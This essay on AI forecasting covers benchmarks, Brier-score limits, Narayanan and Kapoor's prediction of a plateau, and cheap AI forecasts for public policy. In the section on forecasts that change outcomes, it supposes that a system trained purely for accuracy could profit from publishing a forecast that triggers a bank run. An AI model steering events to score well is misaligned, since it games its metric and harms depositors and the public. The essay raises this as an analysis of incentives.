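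One recent result points the other way. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup. But a single tournament of about 50 questions can't establish a lasting lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be "meaningful". They consider people's imperfect calibration a minor limitation, but acknowledge that it is unclear how much allowance to make for it. If an AI system won only through better calibration, both sides could claim to be right.

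Nobody knows how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters score 68.9 on the Brier Index, which Harford explains is what someone would get by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened. If the true probability of every event on the test were either 10% or 90%, a forecaster who knew all these probabilities would score 70, so superforecasters would have almost no room to improve. But the human score is also compatible with true probabilities of 3% or 97%, in which case the same forecaster would score about 83.

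A game that researchers can replay avoids this uncertainty. In a November 2026 version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues played eight Freeciv games to turn 60 and then continued each 1,000 times. If something happens in 600 of the continuations, its true probability is about 60%, and even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Someone who says 75% would average 0.2625, and the extra 0.0225 is avoidable error. Lee and colleagues scored 24 models on such questions. If trained forecasters answered the same questions, researchers could measure how much avoidable error people make, at least in the game.

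Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much else but has found no decisive refutation of this prediction, and treats it as a test case for AI's other skills. If AI forecasting levels off near the best human performance, persuasion and research may also level off, at least for a while. If it keeps improving, Alexander expects other skills to do the same. Alexander thinks the answer should be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

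The first inference is weak. A plateau in forecasting might come from randomness in world events, which mathematical proofs don't have. It might also come from questions so easy that all good forecasters score about the same. AI could therefore stop improving on geopolitical questions and still become far better than people at research.

Even if forecasting accuracy has a limit, AI forecasting can still help a strategist consider more options. An AI only as accurate as a superforecaster can examine thousands of possible moves while a human team considers one.

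Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument, which holds even if their prediction is wrong. They say what matters is an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, and want to prevent highly capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In the airline example, this would mean controlling who can change the fares, however good the forecast is. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats foresight as power in itself, but it is weaker if people willingly give a successful forecaster money and authority. Their discussion of arms races also leaves out military AI, where an advantage over an opponent might matter most.

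In November 2026 the two returned to the subject with a co-author in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They don't mention a limit on forecasting in any of their four theses. They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Tournament questions are checkable, while most strategic problems are open-ended, so this gap is another reason not to treat a forecasting score as a measure of strategic skill.

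### When a forecast changes the outcome

A strategist needs to forecast what each of its options would cause, and even an accurate conditional forecast may not show this. Alexander imagines Democrats asking an AI whom to nominate for president. The AI gives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%, but only because the party would probably nominate a socialist during an economic crisis, which voters would blame on President Trump. If the party chose its nominee based on these probabilities, it could pick the weaker candidate.

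A published forecast can also change the event it describes. If a forecast of a 60% chance of invasion leads a government to reinforce its border and the attackers give up, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.36 even though it helped prevent the invasion.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 20% that their bank will fail this month, in which case its true chance of failing is 5%. A forecast of 20% or more starts a run, and the bank then fails 99% of the time. The forecaster has two ways of being accurate:

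| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Publishing a forecast of a bank run can change the chance that one happens. If either of two forecasts would be correct once published, the one that makes the outcome more certain gets a better expected Brier score. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only on the assumption that the forecaster can't affect the event. A system trained purely for accuracy would therefore have an incentive to start a bank run if it were influential enough to do so.

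The effect of forecasts on events hardly matters for today's benchmarks, because few people act on an answer submitted to ForecastBench. It would matter if governments and investors all followed the same AI. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. Carissa Véliz, whose book on prediction and power he cites, gives the example that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. Keeping forecasts secret would prevent them from moving markets or starting runs, but only the system's owner would benefit from them.

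### Cheap forecasts for public decisions

Others care more about better decisions by governments, charities and voters than about strategic advantage. For them, parity with human superforecasters already matters because AI makes good forecasts cheap. After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though their agreement doesn't prove that any of them is right.

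At that price, officials could get forecasts for every option they are considering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts among its methods for finding promising policies, along with panels on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. In the November essay, Alexander suggests starting with AI safety. Persuading politicians to use forecasts is hard, but many people who fund AI safety work or advise on AI policy already take forecasts seriously.

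AI policy is also where forecasts are least reliable, since both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander asked two systems how likely the US and China were to agree on a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's political movement was putting much of its money and effort into such a treaty. Alexander kept supporting it, reasoning that the systems probably don't forecast such unusual events well, but admitted to rejecting AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with one of Alexander's beliefs.

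The campaign could still be worthwhile even if both forecasts are right. A funder needs to know how much the money would change the probability of a treaty, which a single forecast of that probability can't show. Raising the chance of a treaty from 1% to 2% is worth more than raising the chance of a smaller reform from 50% to 60% if the treaty would do more than ten times as much good.

People who work with decision-makers see this as the main obstacle. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, written by a forecaster with such clients, argues that more speed, scale and accuracy won't by themselves make forecasts useful to them. De Neufville says decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. He is more hopeful about AI, because it can answer follow-up questions and explore many alternatives with little effort. That would help only if its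 conditional and causal forecasts are good, and researchers have tested those least. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that success in its simulated worlds "does not validate policy recommendations for human societies".

Even reliable forecasts might not change policy. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that public forecasts need reasoning strong enough to persuade people whose identity is tied to a position. Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will have much direct effect, since people already repeat false claims that a chatbot could correct in a moment. A long record of good predictions might slowly build trust.

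Harford's deeper objection is that an organization that asks a machine for the answer can miss out on the thinking behind it. Scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think about what could happen, and a person who gets only the final probability misses that experience, like a student who has AI write an essay. Forecasting may also make people less partisan. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes that found less political polarization among people who took part in forecasting tournaments. One likely reason is that forecasters have to take seriously the outcomes they don't expect.

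This is a good reason for a government to keep practicing forecasting, but not to ignore a more accurate system. In the Kickstarter study, combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation with the results from 0.74 to 0.67, so adding human judgment reduces accuracy when the AI is clearly better. Officials could make their own forecasts first and then compare them with the AI's, which would preserve the exercise Harford values without averaging their errors into the final number. No one would have assembled a team for many questions, so an $8 forecast on those replaces no human discussion.
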